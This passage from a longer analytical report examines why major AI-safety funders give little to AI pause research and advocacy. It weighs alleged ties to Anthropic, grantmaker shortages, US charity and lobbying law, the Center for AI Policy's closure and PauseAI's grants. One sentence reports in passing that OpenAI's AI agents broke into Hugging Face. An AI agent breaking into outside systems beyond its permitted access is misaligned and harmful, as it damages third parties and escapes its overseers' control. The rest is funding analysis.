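Karnofsky's own record fits more than one interpretation. In 2023 he supported an immediate pause, which simple loyalty would not explain, but he put his practical hopes in responsible scaling, which Anthropic had adopted a month earlier.

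### Elmore's allegation

Holly Elmore, the executive director of PauseAI US, has made the most direct accusation. According to Transformer, she said Coefficient had not funded her group "because they serve Anthropic's interests". She dates the refusal to 2023, when Coefficient was still called Open Philanthropy. She said its staff gave her "nonsensical reasons" for not exploring a pause as a policy or a subject for advocacy, and lied to get her to drop the idea.

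This is an allegation about motive, and her account does not include the evidence needed to check it. She doesn't repeat the reasons, identify who gave them, or explain how she later learned that they were false. An email or a note of the meeting would help. It might show, for example, that the staff made the same case for responsible scaling that Karnofsky made in public that October, a case one could consider mistaken but sincere.

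Her account is more useful as evidence that Open Philanthropy made a deliberate choice. If its staff gave her reasons, even bad ones, someone there had thought about a pause at least briefly and decided against it. But a refusal to "explore" the subject could also mean they never studied it properly, which would be closer to inertia.

Several people disputed her explanation. One pointed out that a group would get no money whether a funder strongly opposed it or found it slightly less promising than the last project the funder supported. Another thought people simply disagreed about whether a pause movement would work, how much safety work was possible inside the companies, and how likely a catastrophe was.

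Elmore replied that the disagreement went deeper. She thought many effective altruists assumed that AI safety required good relations with the companies. One of her supporters added that people who hoped for a well-paid job at Anthropic had a reason to keep quiet about a pause. This general argument about incentives is plausible, but it is not evidence about the 2023 decision.

Elmore did not think PauseAI US was especially short of funders, which she said included the Future of Life Institute and SFF. She projected a budget of $440,000, about the same as the year before. The group's spending in 2025 was estimated at $200,000 from its known grants. If it spent $440,000 instead, the two campaign groups together had about $640,000, or 0.11% of what the main funders gave.

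### Open Philanthropy's critics of AI companies

Luke Muehlhauser, the Open Philanthropy grantmaker who had argued with Habryka about Good Ventures' influence, also responded to doubts that the organisation tolerated criticism of AI companies. He posted a list of staff members and grantees who had publicly criticised the leading ones. It would be odd for people who depended on Open Philanthropy to do so if it existed to protect those companies.

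He called the list a convenience sample, meaning that a colleague had gathered whatever examples were easy to find. It shows that some people felt free to criticise the companies, but not how many others kept quiet. The list also had mistakes. Habryka questioned whether one of the journalists on it had ever received money from Open Philanthropy, and Muehlhauser confirmed that two of them worked for a publication Open Philanthropy had never funded.

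Habryka also asked about a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. Muehlhauser said Open Philanthropy had funded the centre before and would consider doing so again. Habryka remembered that the centre had avoided Open Philanthropy's money for a time because of a conflict of interest, so at least one recipient may have taken such conflicts seriously enough to give up funding.

Sorting the list by company would make it more informative. One forum commenter worried that people hoping for Anthropic's money might go easy on Anthropic and be especially hard on OpenAI, and criticism of OpenAI alone would not address that worry. Criticizing a company is also different from supporting a pause, since someone can want Anthropic to publish better safety reports and still want it to keep training models.

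Another piece of evidence in Coefficient's favour has the same problem. In November 2025 Coefficient gave $36 million to Redwood Research, which OpenAI later brought in to help analyse how its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Coefficient does fund scrutiny of AI companies, but OpenAI is Anthropic's main rival and had asked for this scrutiny.

Smith (2026) put the suspicion to Alexander Berger in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation," Berger answered. He did not think Coefficient had the same personal stakes as others in the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI. A chief executive would probably say this whether or not it was true, so the denial is weak evidence. Still, Berger has run the organisation since 2023, and Karnofsky no longer works there, so its most obvious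 family tie to Anthropic is now through a former leader.

### The money expected from share listings

A company's staff can be rich on paper but have little to give away until a stock market listing lets them sell their shares. In May 2026 Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that AI wealth, mainly from listings of Anthropic and OpenAI, would create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. Berger told Smith that if donors spent 10% of this a year, they would give roughly $40 billion annually, or four to five times what the Gates Foundation spends.

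The estimate assumes that both companies go public successfully, and so far only one has. Anthropic joined the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 and raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). At the offer price of $83 a share, the company was worth about $1.1 trillion, or $1.5 trillion including shares it may still have to issue, for example to staff. The $2 trillion figure in the title of The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) also includes those shares.

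OpenAI is further from going public. *OpenAI's IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount* (Estrada, 2026) reported in September that chief executive Sam Altman would not rush to list the company. By 1 December OpenAI had moved its expected listing to the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). It had also cut the valuation it sought in private fundraising from at least $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion, because investors had shown less interest than it expected.

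Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, according to Fortune (2026). Transformer calculated that the pledges totaled $37.8 billion, based on a Forbes estimate that each founder owned about 1.8% of the company, then valued at $380 billion. At a valuation of $1.1 trillion, the pledges would be worth about $110 billion, or somewhat less if new share issues have reduced the founders' stakes. If the founders gave away a tenth of that each year and a tenth of their gifts went to AI safety, the field would get $1.1 billion a year, more than half of what its main funders expect to give in 2026.

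Most of this money will not arrive immediately. The founders may have to wait up to a year after the listing to sell their shares, and most other existing holders up to 180 days. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day. Charitable pledges may lapse or take decades to fulfil, and donors still running a company rarely have much time to choose grants.

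Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) anticipates a surge of philanthropy from the AI boom and describes preparations for even larger growth in 2027 and 2028. Coefficient is recruiting donors who can give more than $250,000 a year, and in October 2026 it appointed Joe Huston to lead its work with them. It therefore has a reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic's staff, who are potential donors.

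Transformer wrote that PauseAI and MIRI are unlikely to receive much of the money, while groups that test models or do alignment research could receive a lot. Karnofsky has pointed out that Anthropic's employees could become major donors to the nonprofits that might review the company's safety claims. He also favours persuading companies to take safety measures that do not slow them down. A donor who shared that view would have little reason to fund a pause campaign, even if they had no financial motive to oppose one.

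Anthropic plans a separate fund holding 5% of its shares, which would be worth about $55 billion at the lower valuation. According to Olson, the company says the fund's shares will not be used for lobbying or political giving. That would exclude much pause advocacy but apparently not research on a treaty. AI companies also sometimes fund supporters of regulation. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports political candidates who favour AI safety rules, though such rules usually restrict a company much less than a halt to training would.

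Expected gifts are a poor explanation for refusals in 2023, because Anthropic first let its employees sell shares in a company-run offer in February 2026. Pause work also received more money in 2026, when the listing was close, than in 2025. But the incentive is now much stronger. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on those companies' valuations. An organisation that helped bring about a pause could reduce its own future income, even if none of its current donors objected.

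### Rules to limit the conflict

On 22 October 2026, Coefficient Giving announced that when it and Good Ventures invest in for-profit AI and biosecurity companies, they will by default give any resulting shares straight to the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that provides mosquito nets. Coefficient states that it "will not retain any financial interest" in the companies it recommends for such investments. According to Manifund, the rule is meant to keep Coefficient's funding of AI policy independent of companies that the policy would affect. The investments could total hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027.

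The rule deals well with the conflict those investments would create. But it applies only to future practice, and Coefficient's statement does not extend it to shares that individual donors own. It also does not cover friendships or expected gifts. A small financial link remains even for the investments it covers, because Coefficient also supports malaria prevention, and a fall in AI shares would leave the charity with less money.

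The Astralis Foundation, which pools money from more than a dozen donors, accepts nothing from major AI companies or their employees. This policy removes much of the incentive to please future donors from the industry, though a donor who works elsewhere could still own AI shares.

Recipients' policies vary more. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies, their executives, or anyone it works with directly on major decisions about risk. Epoch AI accepts money from large AI companies. The Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and MIRI had no published policy on gifts from company staff. The Center for AI Safety and FAR AI also sit on the panel that advised SFF on disputed grants. A clear policy would be useful there because, without one, a rejected applicant can't tell whether a panel member's own donors might have influenced its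 advice.

### Shareholders who support restrictions

Tallinn is a good test of the shareholding theory. He led Anthropic's first funding round and had earlier invested in DeepMind, yet his priorities for SFF include restricting AI through measures such as data centre certification and liability laws, either of which could lower the value of AI shares. Elmore herself says that SFF has also supported PauseAI US.

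Tallinn has other people evaluate grants, and one commenter on a PauseAI appeal said this was because of Tallinn's investments. If so, the arrangement limits how much his shares influence the grants, but it gives more influence to the evaluators' friendships and career hopes. The same commenter thought the evaluators might favour the industry more than they realised.

Tallinn's case shows that owning AI shares doesn't always turn a donor against restrictions, but it could still make a typical donor less enthusiastic about them. Tallinn may care unusually strongly about AI risk, or be rich enough that losing his shares would hardly affect him.

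Moskovitz is a second exception, since he gave to MIRI when Anthropic was worth far more than when he invested. Astralis refuses the industry's money, but the grantees Manifund names are a legal institute's European team, a safety centre in Singapore and a governance institute. None of them is a pause campaign. If shareholdings were the main obstacle, we would expect the opposite pattern. The comparison is less informative about personal ties, because those would influence the advisers who decide which proposals a donor sees.

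## Limits of staff, applicants and charity law

Work on pausing AI could also go unfunded without any funder objecting to it. A funder might lack the staff to read proposals, receive no good ones, or find that the legal checks take more time than a small grant justifies. These explanations are easier to examine than suspicions about motive, because funders have described some of these limits themselves.

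### Too few grantmakers

In its September 2026 update, Coefficient Giving named staff time as the main limit on its impact. Luke Muehlhauser had made the same complaint that May in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026). He expected a new AI grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in their first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. Without that hire, the money would usually go unspent for another year. Coefficient often hired fewer people in a round than it had planned, and it had just extended a deadline because too few had applied.

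When staff are this scarce, a treaty-research group could go unfunded without anyone rejecting it. Coefficient organises most of its AI teams by theme, so the group first needs a grantmaker whose theme it fits, and that person may never have met a treaty researcher. If a proposal arrives, it competes for the grantmaker's time with organisations they already know, which are quicker to assess and can usually spend more. Once funded, those organisations hire people, produce more work and return with larger plans, so funding grows where people already work.

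Some of this is rational. A grantmaker who is short of time but not money should rank grants by how much good they do per hour of staff time:

good per hour = (good per dollar) × (size of the grant) ÷ (hours needed to assess it)

If a $68 million renewal takes 200 hours to assess and a $500,000 grant to a new treaty team takes 50, the renewal moves $340,000 per hour of staff time and the new grant moves $10,000. The hours are invented, but the grant sizes are realistic. The treaty team would have to do more than 34 times as much good per dollar as the renewal to be the better use of staff time. If money were scarcer than staff time, the team would only have to do more good per dollar.

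Coefficient's recent grants only partly fit this account. It made most of its catastrophic-risk grants above $20 million in 2026. Epoch AI and Redwood Research were existing grantees. Epoch's $68 million renewal was more than double what Coefficient had given it over the previous four years, and Redwood received $70 million or more. But Coefficient's largest AI safety grant ever, $160 million, went to a new organisation, Resolution, and another $10 million went to Jacob Tsimerman's new institute. New organisations therefore received about $170 million of the $308 million in these four grants. Coefficient chose the four as examples for a public update, so they may not be typical, but they suggest that being new is less of an obstacle than working on an unfamiliar subject, since both new organisations work on technical AI safety or recruit for it.

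### How much the shortage explains

A shortage of staff explains why Coefficient leaves good proposals unfunded, but not which ones. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it, and Tsimerman's grant took only 12 days. At that speed, Coefficient could have investigated a small pause group at some point in the past year. If it always leaves pause work until last, someone there has chosen to do so, though perhaps without much thought.

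The blogger Scott Alexander, who sometimes evaluates grants for SFF, doubted that the shortage was as severe as Muehlhauser said. He could immediately name five organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million well. SFF hires people for a month or two to direct millions of dollars to groups like these, and some of them don't have long experience in AI safety. He argued that Coefficient could do the same, unless SFF's approach is doing harm.

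Muehlhauser gave several reasons why good organisations might still be short of money. Some wanted to depend less on Coefficient. Others could use more money, but not well enough to meet Coefficient's standard. Some had only recently become able to spend more, and his staff couldn't reassess every grantee every few months. Others were waiting in a queue that nobody had time to work through. Turning down an organisation that falls below the standard is a deliberate choice, while leaving one in the queue is almost entirely inertia. He didn't say how many were in each position, and neither he nor Alexander mentioned a pause group.

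He also explained that staff now spend more time designing new organisations and finding people to run them, which takes far longer per dollar than answering applications. Coefficient had closed one of its open calls for proposals to free up that time. This makes sense if its staff know what the field needs, but it disadvantages anyone whose idea they haven't thought of.

Caleb Parikh, who led the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) until it closed in August 2026, doubts that more hours of evaluation would solve the largest problem. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026), he argues that the field mainly needs to get better at noticing underrated considerations and acting on them. Full-time grantmakers spend little time building organisations or doing technical work, so they rarely develop enough understanding to be confident in an overlooked or "low status" idea. If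 he is right, Coefficient could still pass over pause work even if it doubled its staff.

But Coefficient, the largest funder, is aware of at least one part of pause research. Muehlhauser's examples of projects that ought to exist included ones to build and promote technology for verifying agreements. By 2026, then, the obstacle for verification was either that Coefficient had not found the right people or that it had put other projects first.

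### The supply of pause researchers

No one seems to have counted the people who could do pause research. The work requires lawyers and arms control experts to design treaties, and chip engineers and computer security specialists to work on verification. Few people know both AI and one of these fields well. One academic who advises the OECD and the United Nations complained of seeing the same exhausted people from universities and civil society at every meeting, all fitting the work around teaching and research.

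There are probably enough people for a modest programme, though. The 2025 count found about 200 full-time AI governance researchers in the United States, but it left out Britain, where the Centre for the Governance of AI alone had 32 research positions. If one in twenty of the US researchers switched to pause research, they would make a team of ten. At $200,000 each, the team would cost $2 million a year, less than a third of MIRI's expected budget for 2025. Engineers who could build verification hardware would be harder to recruit, because they can earn far more at a chip company.

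A former employee of the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a lobbying group in Washington, says that more than ten fellowships prepare people for AI safety research but none leads directly into advocacy. A fellow in AI governance can choose to write about treaty enforcement if a supervisor agrees, but the next career step is less clear. Universities hire mainly in established disciplines, and a young lawyer who spends three years on a treaty that no government has proposed takes a career risk.

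*EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* (2026), the announcement of the LTFF's successor, says the shortage is of organisations. The field has many courses and fellowships for individuals, but much less help for people who want to start something. Would-be founders must weigh a safe job against months of uncertain fundraising, and a first grant of $25,000 can decide whether a pilot project happens. The number of founders therefore depends partly on what funders do. Muehlhauser agrees that founders are scarce, but says grantmakers can find more by spending more time looking. Much of Coefficient's success in creating organisations has come from people outside its immediate networks.

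Funders say they lack good proposals. Muehlhauser wrote that Coefficient had not received good applications for many critical gaps, though he did not single out verification or any other pause research. Applicants in general are not scarce. Manifund reports that grantmaking.ai, a new funding platform, received 581 applications for a $1 million round in 2026. Reviewers endorsed 91, but only 33 projects received money. The number of applications that concerned a pause is unknown.

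A shortage of staff can also turn into a shortage of money within a year. Jason Green-Lowe, who ran CAIP, estimated in May 2025 that a year earlier it had taken him about 80 hours to find and recruit each new employee and one hour to raise the money to pay them. By the time he wrote this, he had a full team but could not pay it.

Supporters of a pause can reasonably respond to the claim that too few people do this work by saying that people don't train for jobs nobody pays for. If funders wait for strong applicants and potential applicants wait for funding, both can correctly report a shortage. A funder could find out which shortage came first by reserving money for pause research and publishing the number and quality of proposals before and after. If many good proposals arrived within months, the researchers were already there and lacked only money. If they arrived two or three years later,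 people had needed time to train. If they never came, either too few people were able to do the work or too few wanted to.

Other data would be easier to collect. MIRI could publish how many qualified people apply for each job on its governance team. Fellowships could record which topics their fellows first proposed and which they ended up studying. They could also ask fellows who dropped a pause topic why they dropped it. Funders that already invite verification proposals could publish how many they receive.

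### Grantmakers' political experience

Green-Lowe, who also counted American governance researchers and advocates, blames the choice of grantmakers more than their number. In 2025 he examined the LinkedIn profiles and biographies of people working on AI safety grants at Open Philanthropy, Longview, Macroscopic, the LTFF and SFF. He looked for several years of experience in politics or government, including at least one job persuading others to adopt a political position.

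He found one person who clearly qualified as a political expert. He counted five doubtful cases as half an expert each and ten people with minor experience as 15% each, for a total of five. By the same method he counted 19 researchers, nearly four for every political expert. Since the field also employed more than three researchers for every advocate, he concluded that grantmakers favour research because they understand it better and know the people who do it.

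The similarity of the two ratios is some evidence for Green-Lowe's explanation, but a funder that had decided for good reasons to pay for research would also hire people who could judge it. Green-Lowe thinks he has ruled out such reasons, but many grantmakers would disagree. By the time he published his findings, funders had already begun to look for the kind of people he wanted them to hire. Open Philanthropy hired a governance specialist in April 2025, and Longview advertised for an AI policy expert that June. If their grants to advocacy rise sharply as a result, without any new argument for advocacy, his explanation will seem more plausible.

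His theory also can't explain a shortage of money for studying a pause, though a bias towards research might explain why PauseAI struggles to raise money. Grantmakers with research backgrounds should like a 100-page treaty proposal, even if a protest makes them uncomfortable.

Green-Lowe also wanted funders to score proposals against written criteria. He had spent five years managing grant competitions for homelessness services in about 30 American counties, where applicants could see how many points each result was worth. An LTFF manager told him that no functioning fund had formal criteria. This was wrong, since Green-Lowe could point to several that did. The LTFF scored each application from -5 to +5, and at one point required an average of 2.9, but it did not define what earned a point. Another grantmaker worried that applicants would pursue the targets for their own sake, for example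 by arranging hundreds of pointless meetings with congressional staff. That concern is fair, but written scores would at least show whether a funder had considered a pause proposal and what it disliked.

### The closure of the Center for AI Policy

Four volunteers with no political experience started CAIP in June 2023. It lobbied Congress to require independent safety audits of the most advanced AI systems, with a small government office that could block a system's release if the audit was inadequate. CAIP did not campaign for a pause, but it wanted the government to know who owned large numbers of AI chips so that it could impose a pause later.

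Green-Lowe explained that a global moratorium would probably reduce the risk more than audits if governments could enact and enforce one. But when CAIP raised a ban or pause with congressional staff, the staff tended to stare blankly and end the meeting soon afterwards. When CAIP talked about audits, staff invited it back and sometimes asked for comments on their own bills. This is first-hand evidence for the fear that asking for a pause makes policymakers less willing to listen to advocates, but it comes from one group and shows only that meetings went badly. Green-Lowe did not report that the same staff refused to see CAIP again, or that they held the subject against anyone else.

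By May 2025, CAIP had held 406 meetings with congressional offices. It had ten staff and needed at least $1.6 million a year, but had only about $150,000 left, enough for roughly five weeks. In 2024, several donors had promised six-figure sums after a half-hour call, but in 2025 its funding fell by more than half. Open Philanthropy, Longview, Macroscopic, the LTFF, Manifund and MIRI had all turned it down or not replied, as had Scott Alexander and JueYan Zhang, who runs the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund. Green-Lowe said none of them shared a specific criticism. They told him that other projects looked more promising, that politics no longer seemed an effective way to make AI safer, or that they had heard CAIP was not a good use of money. CAIP closed soon afterwards.

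Green-Lowe published two of the rejections. Open Philanthropy praised CAIP's policy ideas but questioned its "political aptitudes" and the strength of its lobbying record. It also referred to an "especially high bar" for groups with CAIP's legal status, because donations to them are politically sensitive and taxed less favourably, which makes money for them scarce. Longview wrote that CAIP was doing good work, but that its donors could not afford to fund all the opportunities in AI policy that were more promising. Green-Lowe found both replies too vague to act on. Open Philanthropy's email does contain criticisms, but no scores or comparison with other applicants.

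A former member of CAIP's policy team later gave a less flattering account of the organization. He said it had hired too quickly and put some people in the wrong jobs, and that disagreement about strategy had contributed to two founding members leaving early. Conversations with people who knew the funders persuaded him that these mistakes mattered more than he had thought. He still believed funders set too high a standard for advocacy, but he knew of none that had rejected CAIP without at least a brief evaluation, and SFF had supported it more than once.

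CAIP's closure therefore seems to have resulted mostly from deliberate choices, good or bad. It is weak evidence of hostility to a pause, since CAIP didn't ask for one. But if a group with two experienced congressional lobbyists and a fairly moderate bill could not meet Open Philanthropy's standard for advocacy, a group lobbying for a halt would probably have found it harder to do so.

### What American law allows

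The "less favourable" tax treatment in Open Philanthropy's email comes from American law. Donors can deduct gifts to charities, known as 501(c)(3) organisations after a section of the tax code, but these charities may do only limited lobbying. A 501(c)(4) organisation such as CAIP can lobby without limit for its cause, but its donors get no charitable deduction.

Most public charities can opt into a clear spending limit for lobbying. The limit is 20% of the first $500,000 a charity spends on its charitable purposes each year, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000 and 5% of the rest, up to $1 million. No more than a quarter of the limit can go to grassroots lobbying, which means urging the public to contact legislators about a particular law. The figures below show what the limit would be at some of the budgets already discussed, if each group were a charity that had opted in.

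| Annual spending | Example | Total lobbying allowed | Grassroots lobbying allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $440,000 | PauseAI US's projected budget | $88,000 | $22,000 |
| $1.6M | CAIP's minimum budget | $230,000 | $57,500 |
| $7M | The top of MIRI's estimate for 2025 | $500,000 | $125,000 |
| $17M or more | No group discussed here | $1M | $250,000 |

As a charity, CAIP could have spent only about 14% of its budget on lobbying, so it had good reason not to be one. But the law defines lobbying narrowly, as an attempt to influence specific legislation. Asking a company to stop training a model doesn't count, and neither does teaching the public about AI risk without taking a position on a law. A pause group could spend most of its money on protests outside AI companies and remain a charity.

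Private foundations, which usually get their money from one person or family, face stricter rules. Congress introduced these in 1969, partly to stop wealthy families from using tax-favoured money for political influence. A foundation that pays for lobbying owes a penalty tax that starts at 20% of the amount. If it earmarks a grant for lobbying, the grant counts as its own lobbying. A foundation can still give unrestricted support to a public charity that lobbies, or fund the parts of a project that aren't lobbying. For example, if a charity plans a $500,000 project that includes $100,000 of lobbying, a foundation can give up to $400,000 without owing the tax.

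Nonpartisan research is exempt because the law treats it as education. A study can support a particular bill, as long as it presents the facts fully and fairly enough for readers to reach their own conclusions. The charity can't distribute it only to people on one side or use it to urge readers to contact their legislators. A proposed treaty counts as legislation only once the president's representative starts negotiating it with other countries. A foundation could therefore pay for most research on a pause treaty today without coming near the limits.

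The law better explains the shortage of money for lobbying. Suppose a donor saves 35 cents in tax for every dollar given to a charity. A $1 million gift to the charity then costs the donor $650,000, while the same gift to a lobbying group costs the full $1 million. The lobbying group therefore has to do about 54% more good per dollar to be equally attractive. Money already in a foundation is even harder to use for lobbying. Green-Lowe also reported that SFF had announced a limit on its grants to 501(c)(4) groups in 2025.

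But funders accept these drawbacks when they want to support a group. *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors* notes that Americans for Responsible Innovation, a more moderate group, received large grants from Open Philanthropy for both its charitable and its lobbying work. The former CAIP employee guessed that about $20 million of AI safety money goes to direct lobbying each year, though he thought lobbying's share of all funding could be anywhere from 1% to 15%. Even a quarter of that $20 million would be several times the combined budgets of PauseAI and PauseAI US. The same tax rules apply to moderate lobbyists and pause lobbyists, so the rules can't explain why funders fund one and not the other.

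### The end of the Long-Term Future Fund

The LTFF's closure shows how legal trouble can discourage grants that the law permits. Since 2017 the fund had made more than 820 grants, averaging about $42,000 and totaling nearly $35 million. Many went to individuals or to projects with no other funder. The fund belonged to the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that bore the legal and reputational risk.

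In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, Parikh gives several reasons for leaving. Other funders now make many of the same kinds of grants, and he and his colleagues had other work they considered more valuable. Many of the grants that excited him most also went to individuals or for-profit companies, or to work close to policy and nonpartisan advocacy. These grants took disproportionate time and created disproportionate risk for the charity, and he gradually adjusted what he would consider to suit its operations.

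This is a rare first-hand account of a grantmaker narrowing his choices before anyone formally refused him. Habryka had described something similar at Open Philanthropy, where he expected staff to anticipate the wishes of their main donor. At the LTFF the pressure was administrative. A $40,000 grant to a lone treaty researcher might need as much legal checking as a grant ten times larger, and a tired fund manager could reasonably skip it. Parikh doesn't mention dropping a pause proposal for this reason. The administrative work also can't explain much of the total shortfall, because the LTFF recorded only $1.2 million in grants for all of 2025.

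The fund that replaced it, the Transformative AI Fund, still accepts policy-related proposals, and the charity is trying to make them easier to process. Anyone can apply at any time, usually for less than $150,000. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* argues that open applications can uncover projects "nobody thought to ask for", which is what a small pause-research group unknown to grantmakers needs. But the fund had published none of its grants by 1 November 2026, so it is too early to tell whether such groups are getting funded.

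## Donors that fund pause work compared with donors that do not

Donors rarely explain what they refuse to fund, but the differences between them help to test the four explanations. Some hold AI shares, some have hundreds of grantees to protect, and some have no staff. In the summer of 2026, senior people at the AI companies began asking for ways to slow down, which changed the situation for all donors.

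### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | Which donors would give | Which pause work they would favour | What would change once AI companies called for slower progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other work does more good | Those who expect alignment research to fail or come too late | Research if they fear a badly designed pause, advocacy if they think research is crowded | A moderate rise, because an agreement would look more feasible |
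| Fear of political damage | Individuals and small funds with few other grantees to protect | Quiet research and verification | A quick rise, even for advocacy, because asking for a slowdown would sound less extreme |
| Ties to AI companies | Those without AI shares, friends at the companies or hopes of gifts from their staff | Shareholders would avoid anything that made a pause likelier, while friends would mainly avoid protests | More money for what the companies requested, little for campaigns to halt them |
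| Limits of staff, applicants and law | Individuals, regrantors and funds that take open applications | Whatever fits an existing programme, and little lobbying | Nothing for months, then growth as funders hire and people train |

These predictions overlap considerably. Extra money for verification after July 2026 would eventually fit the prediction in every row, so it would do little to distinguish them. Money for protest groups is more informative, because the companies didn't ask for protests. The comparison also covers only a dozen or so donors, and any of them may have reasons the table doesn't list.

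### Donors who gave

Greg Colbourn, a donor, wrote in January 2024 that he felt isolated. He thought advanced AI had about a 90% chance of ending in catastrophe on the current course, and that more alignment research could not prevent this in time. He had already given more than $150,000 to slow AI down, mostly to individuals and to projects too new to be formal organisations. He wanted to form a circle of four to six donors who would each commit about $100,000 over the year, talk once a month and make their own decisions. A reader later asked whether he had gone ahead with it and got no public reply.

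Michael Dickens has given much smaller sums. His Manifund record shows that he has given $15,701 to four projects since 2024, two-thirds of it to PauseAI groups. His main reason was the doubt about alignment research that he expresses throughout his essays. He thought lobbying policymakers might be better than public advocacy, but more people were already lobbying and he couldn't tell which efforts helped. He called PauseAI "the only game in town for public advocacy" and a good bet, but said it was too early to judge its work.

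Another small donor, who posts as Jason, liked PauseAI's willingness to talk about job losses, which voters grasp more easily than extinction. He suspected that public advocacy had so little money partly because of potential funders' ideology. He gave more to PauseAI US after it did well in a vote among readers of an effective altruism forum.

Colbourn and Dickens gave because they were pessimistic about alignment research, which fits the first row of the table. But private donors like them also have no grantees to protect, no proposals to process and no Washington reputation to lose. They would be the most likely to give under almost any of the explanations, so their gifts are little help in deciding which explanation is right.

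The Future of Life Institute (FLI) gave $200,000 to PauseAI US. FLI says the grant supports publicity for the message "Don't build powerful AI systems until we know how to keep them safe". Fear of political damage would not have stopped FLI, because it had organised the 2023 letter and had little reputation for moderation left to protect. The grant was still modest by FLI's standards. Its 2025 list includes $2.3 million for a centre that studies AI risk management and $1 million for HITRECORD, a media company.

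Jaan Tallinn's priorities for the Survival and Flourishing Fund have long included speed limits and off-switches for AI, and Colbourn was already praising them in January 2024. But Tallinn relies on evaluators, who can depart from his priorities. In 2025 they recommended nothing for PauseAI or PauseAI US, but $1.607 million for MIRI. According to the fund, $1,561,000 of that came from the three evaluators on the freedom track and $46,000 from the six on the main track. Neither the fairness track nor the calculation that averaged all twelve evaluators allocated anything to MIRI.

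Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, two of the main-track evaluators, run MIRI and presumably could not score it, which would have lowered its average score. Even so, a fund that relied on the average alone would have turned MIRI down. Most of the evaluators could have backed MIRI but put the money elsewhere, apparently by choice. MIRI got its grant because Tallinn's process lets a small minority of evaluators act on their own judgement.

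### PauseAI US and PauseAI Global

PauseAI US received several Speculation Grants from SFF and then nothing in the main 2024 round. The early grants were a weaker endorsement than they seem, since Manifund reports that over 95% of the applications SFF evaluated in past rounds had received one. They probably just qualified PauseAI US to compete in the main round, so the lack of funding there doesn't necessarily mean SFF changed its mind.

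In a late 2024 appeal, PauseAI US reported that funding had fallen short of expectations and would run out at the end of the year. It asked for $150,000 to reach mid-2025, mostly for the salaries of three full-time staff. The appeal gives no explanation from SFF, so it doesn't show whether the evaluators disliked the idea of a pause, the group's work or its finances. In *Please vote for PauseAI US in the Donation Election*, Elmore described her group as a political organisation "excluded from many common charitable funding sources". PauseAI US could take tax-deductible gifts through Manifund at the time and later became a charity itself, so some of the exclusion must have come from funders' own policies rather than the law.

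The appeal raised $100,000. PauseAI US's account ledger on Manifund shows that $90,000 of this came in one donation, almost certainly from Colbourn, who wrote that he had given one Bitcoin. The $100,000 grant from Manifold for Charity in the American tax filings therefore consisted of gifts that Manifund passed on from individuals, and does not reflect an institution's decision to back PauseAI US.

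PauseAI Global, the international body, did much better in 2026. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) lists $1,497,000 for it and $38,000 for PauseAI's German branch. PauseAI had expected to run out of money in October, and SFF published its results on 30 September. The grant to PauseAI Global is five times what the group said it needed each year to survive. In late 2024 Elmore, who acknowledged her bias, had advised donors to prefer her own group, partly because PauseAI Global then had no full-time employees and put volunteers in leadership positions.

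PauseAI US is not on the 2026 list. It may not have applied, and SFF doesn't publish rejections. But SFF gave $1.5 million to the largest pause campaign, which it would hardly have done if it objected to such campaigns in general or feared having the word "pause" among its grantees. If SFF did turn PauseAI US down, the reason was probably specific to that group, such as its lobbying, its protests outside company offices or the quality of its application.

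The two PauseAI grants make up 2.4% of the $63.13 million that SFF recommended in 2026, up from zero in 2025. The share fell under a broader definition that includes MIRI and the AI Policy Institute, which received 9.4% of the 2025 round and do not appear in the 2026 one. MIRI needed the money less after receiving large private gifts that year.

SFF's two grants and FLI's $200,000 come to about $1.7 million, more than four times the estimate for the campaign groups in 2025. But that is 0.09% of the $1.85 billion expected from all the main funders in 2026, up only slightly from 0.07% the year before.

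### The same donor with different advisers

Dustin Moskovitz, Coefficient Giving's main donor, provided $480,000 of PauseAI Global's grant. Coefficient is not known to have funded a pause campaign and, according to Elmore, turned her down in 2023. Moskovitz has the same shares, friends and public reputation whichever adviser he uses, so they can't easily explain why a grant came through one adviser and not the other.

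Moskovitz probably meant to fund PauseAI Global. In SFF's 2025 round, the donor could decide how far to defer to each evaluator and could adjust the final amounts. If the 2026 round worked the same way, he could have removed a grant that embarrassed him. He also had no reason to think that an intermediary would shield him from criticism.

The comparison therefore suggests that the difference comes from the advisers and how they find and choose grants. Coefficient's staff may have considered pause campaigns and judged them inadequate, or may not have looked at them for years. Their own ties to Anthropic may also have influenced them.

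A weakness of this comparison is that the refusal Elmore describes and the SFF grant are three years apart, and Moskovitz or Coefficient may have changed their minds since. If a pause group applied to Coefficient now, the result would be a better test.

Tallinn and Moskovitz also gave differently within the same round. PauseAI Global and the German branch received 3.1% of Tallinn's money and 1.7% of Moskovitz's. TamperSec and Ulyssean, two companies that build tools for checking how people use AI hardware and software, received 1.1% of Tallinn's money and 2.0% of Moskovitz's. A donor with many policy grantees might well prefer this quieter work to pause advocacy. But the amounts are small, and SFF's software helps decide how the two donors split a grant, so the differences are only weak evidence of what each donor prefers.

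### Donors who chose otherwise

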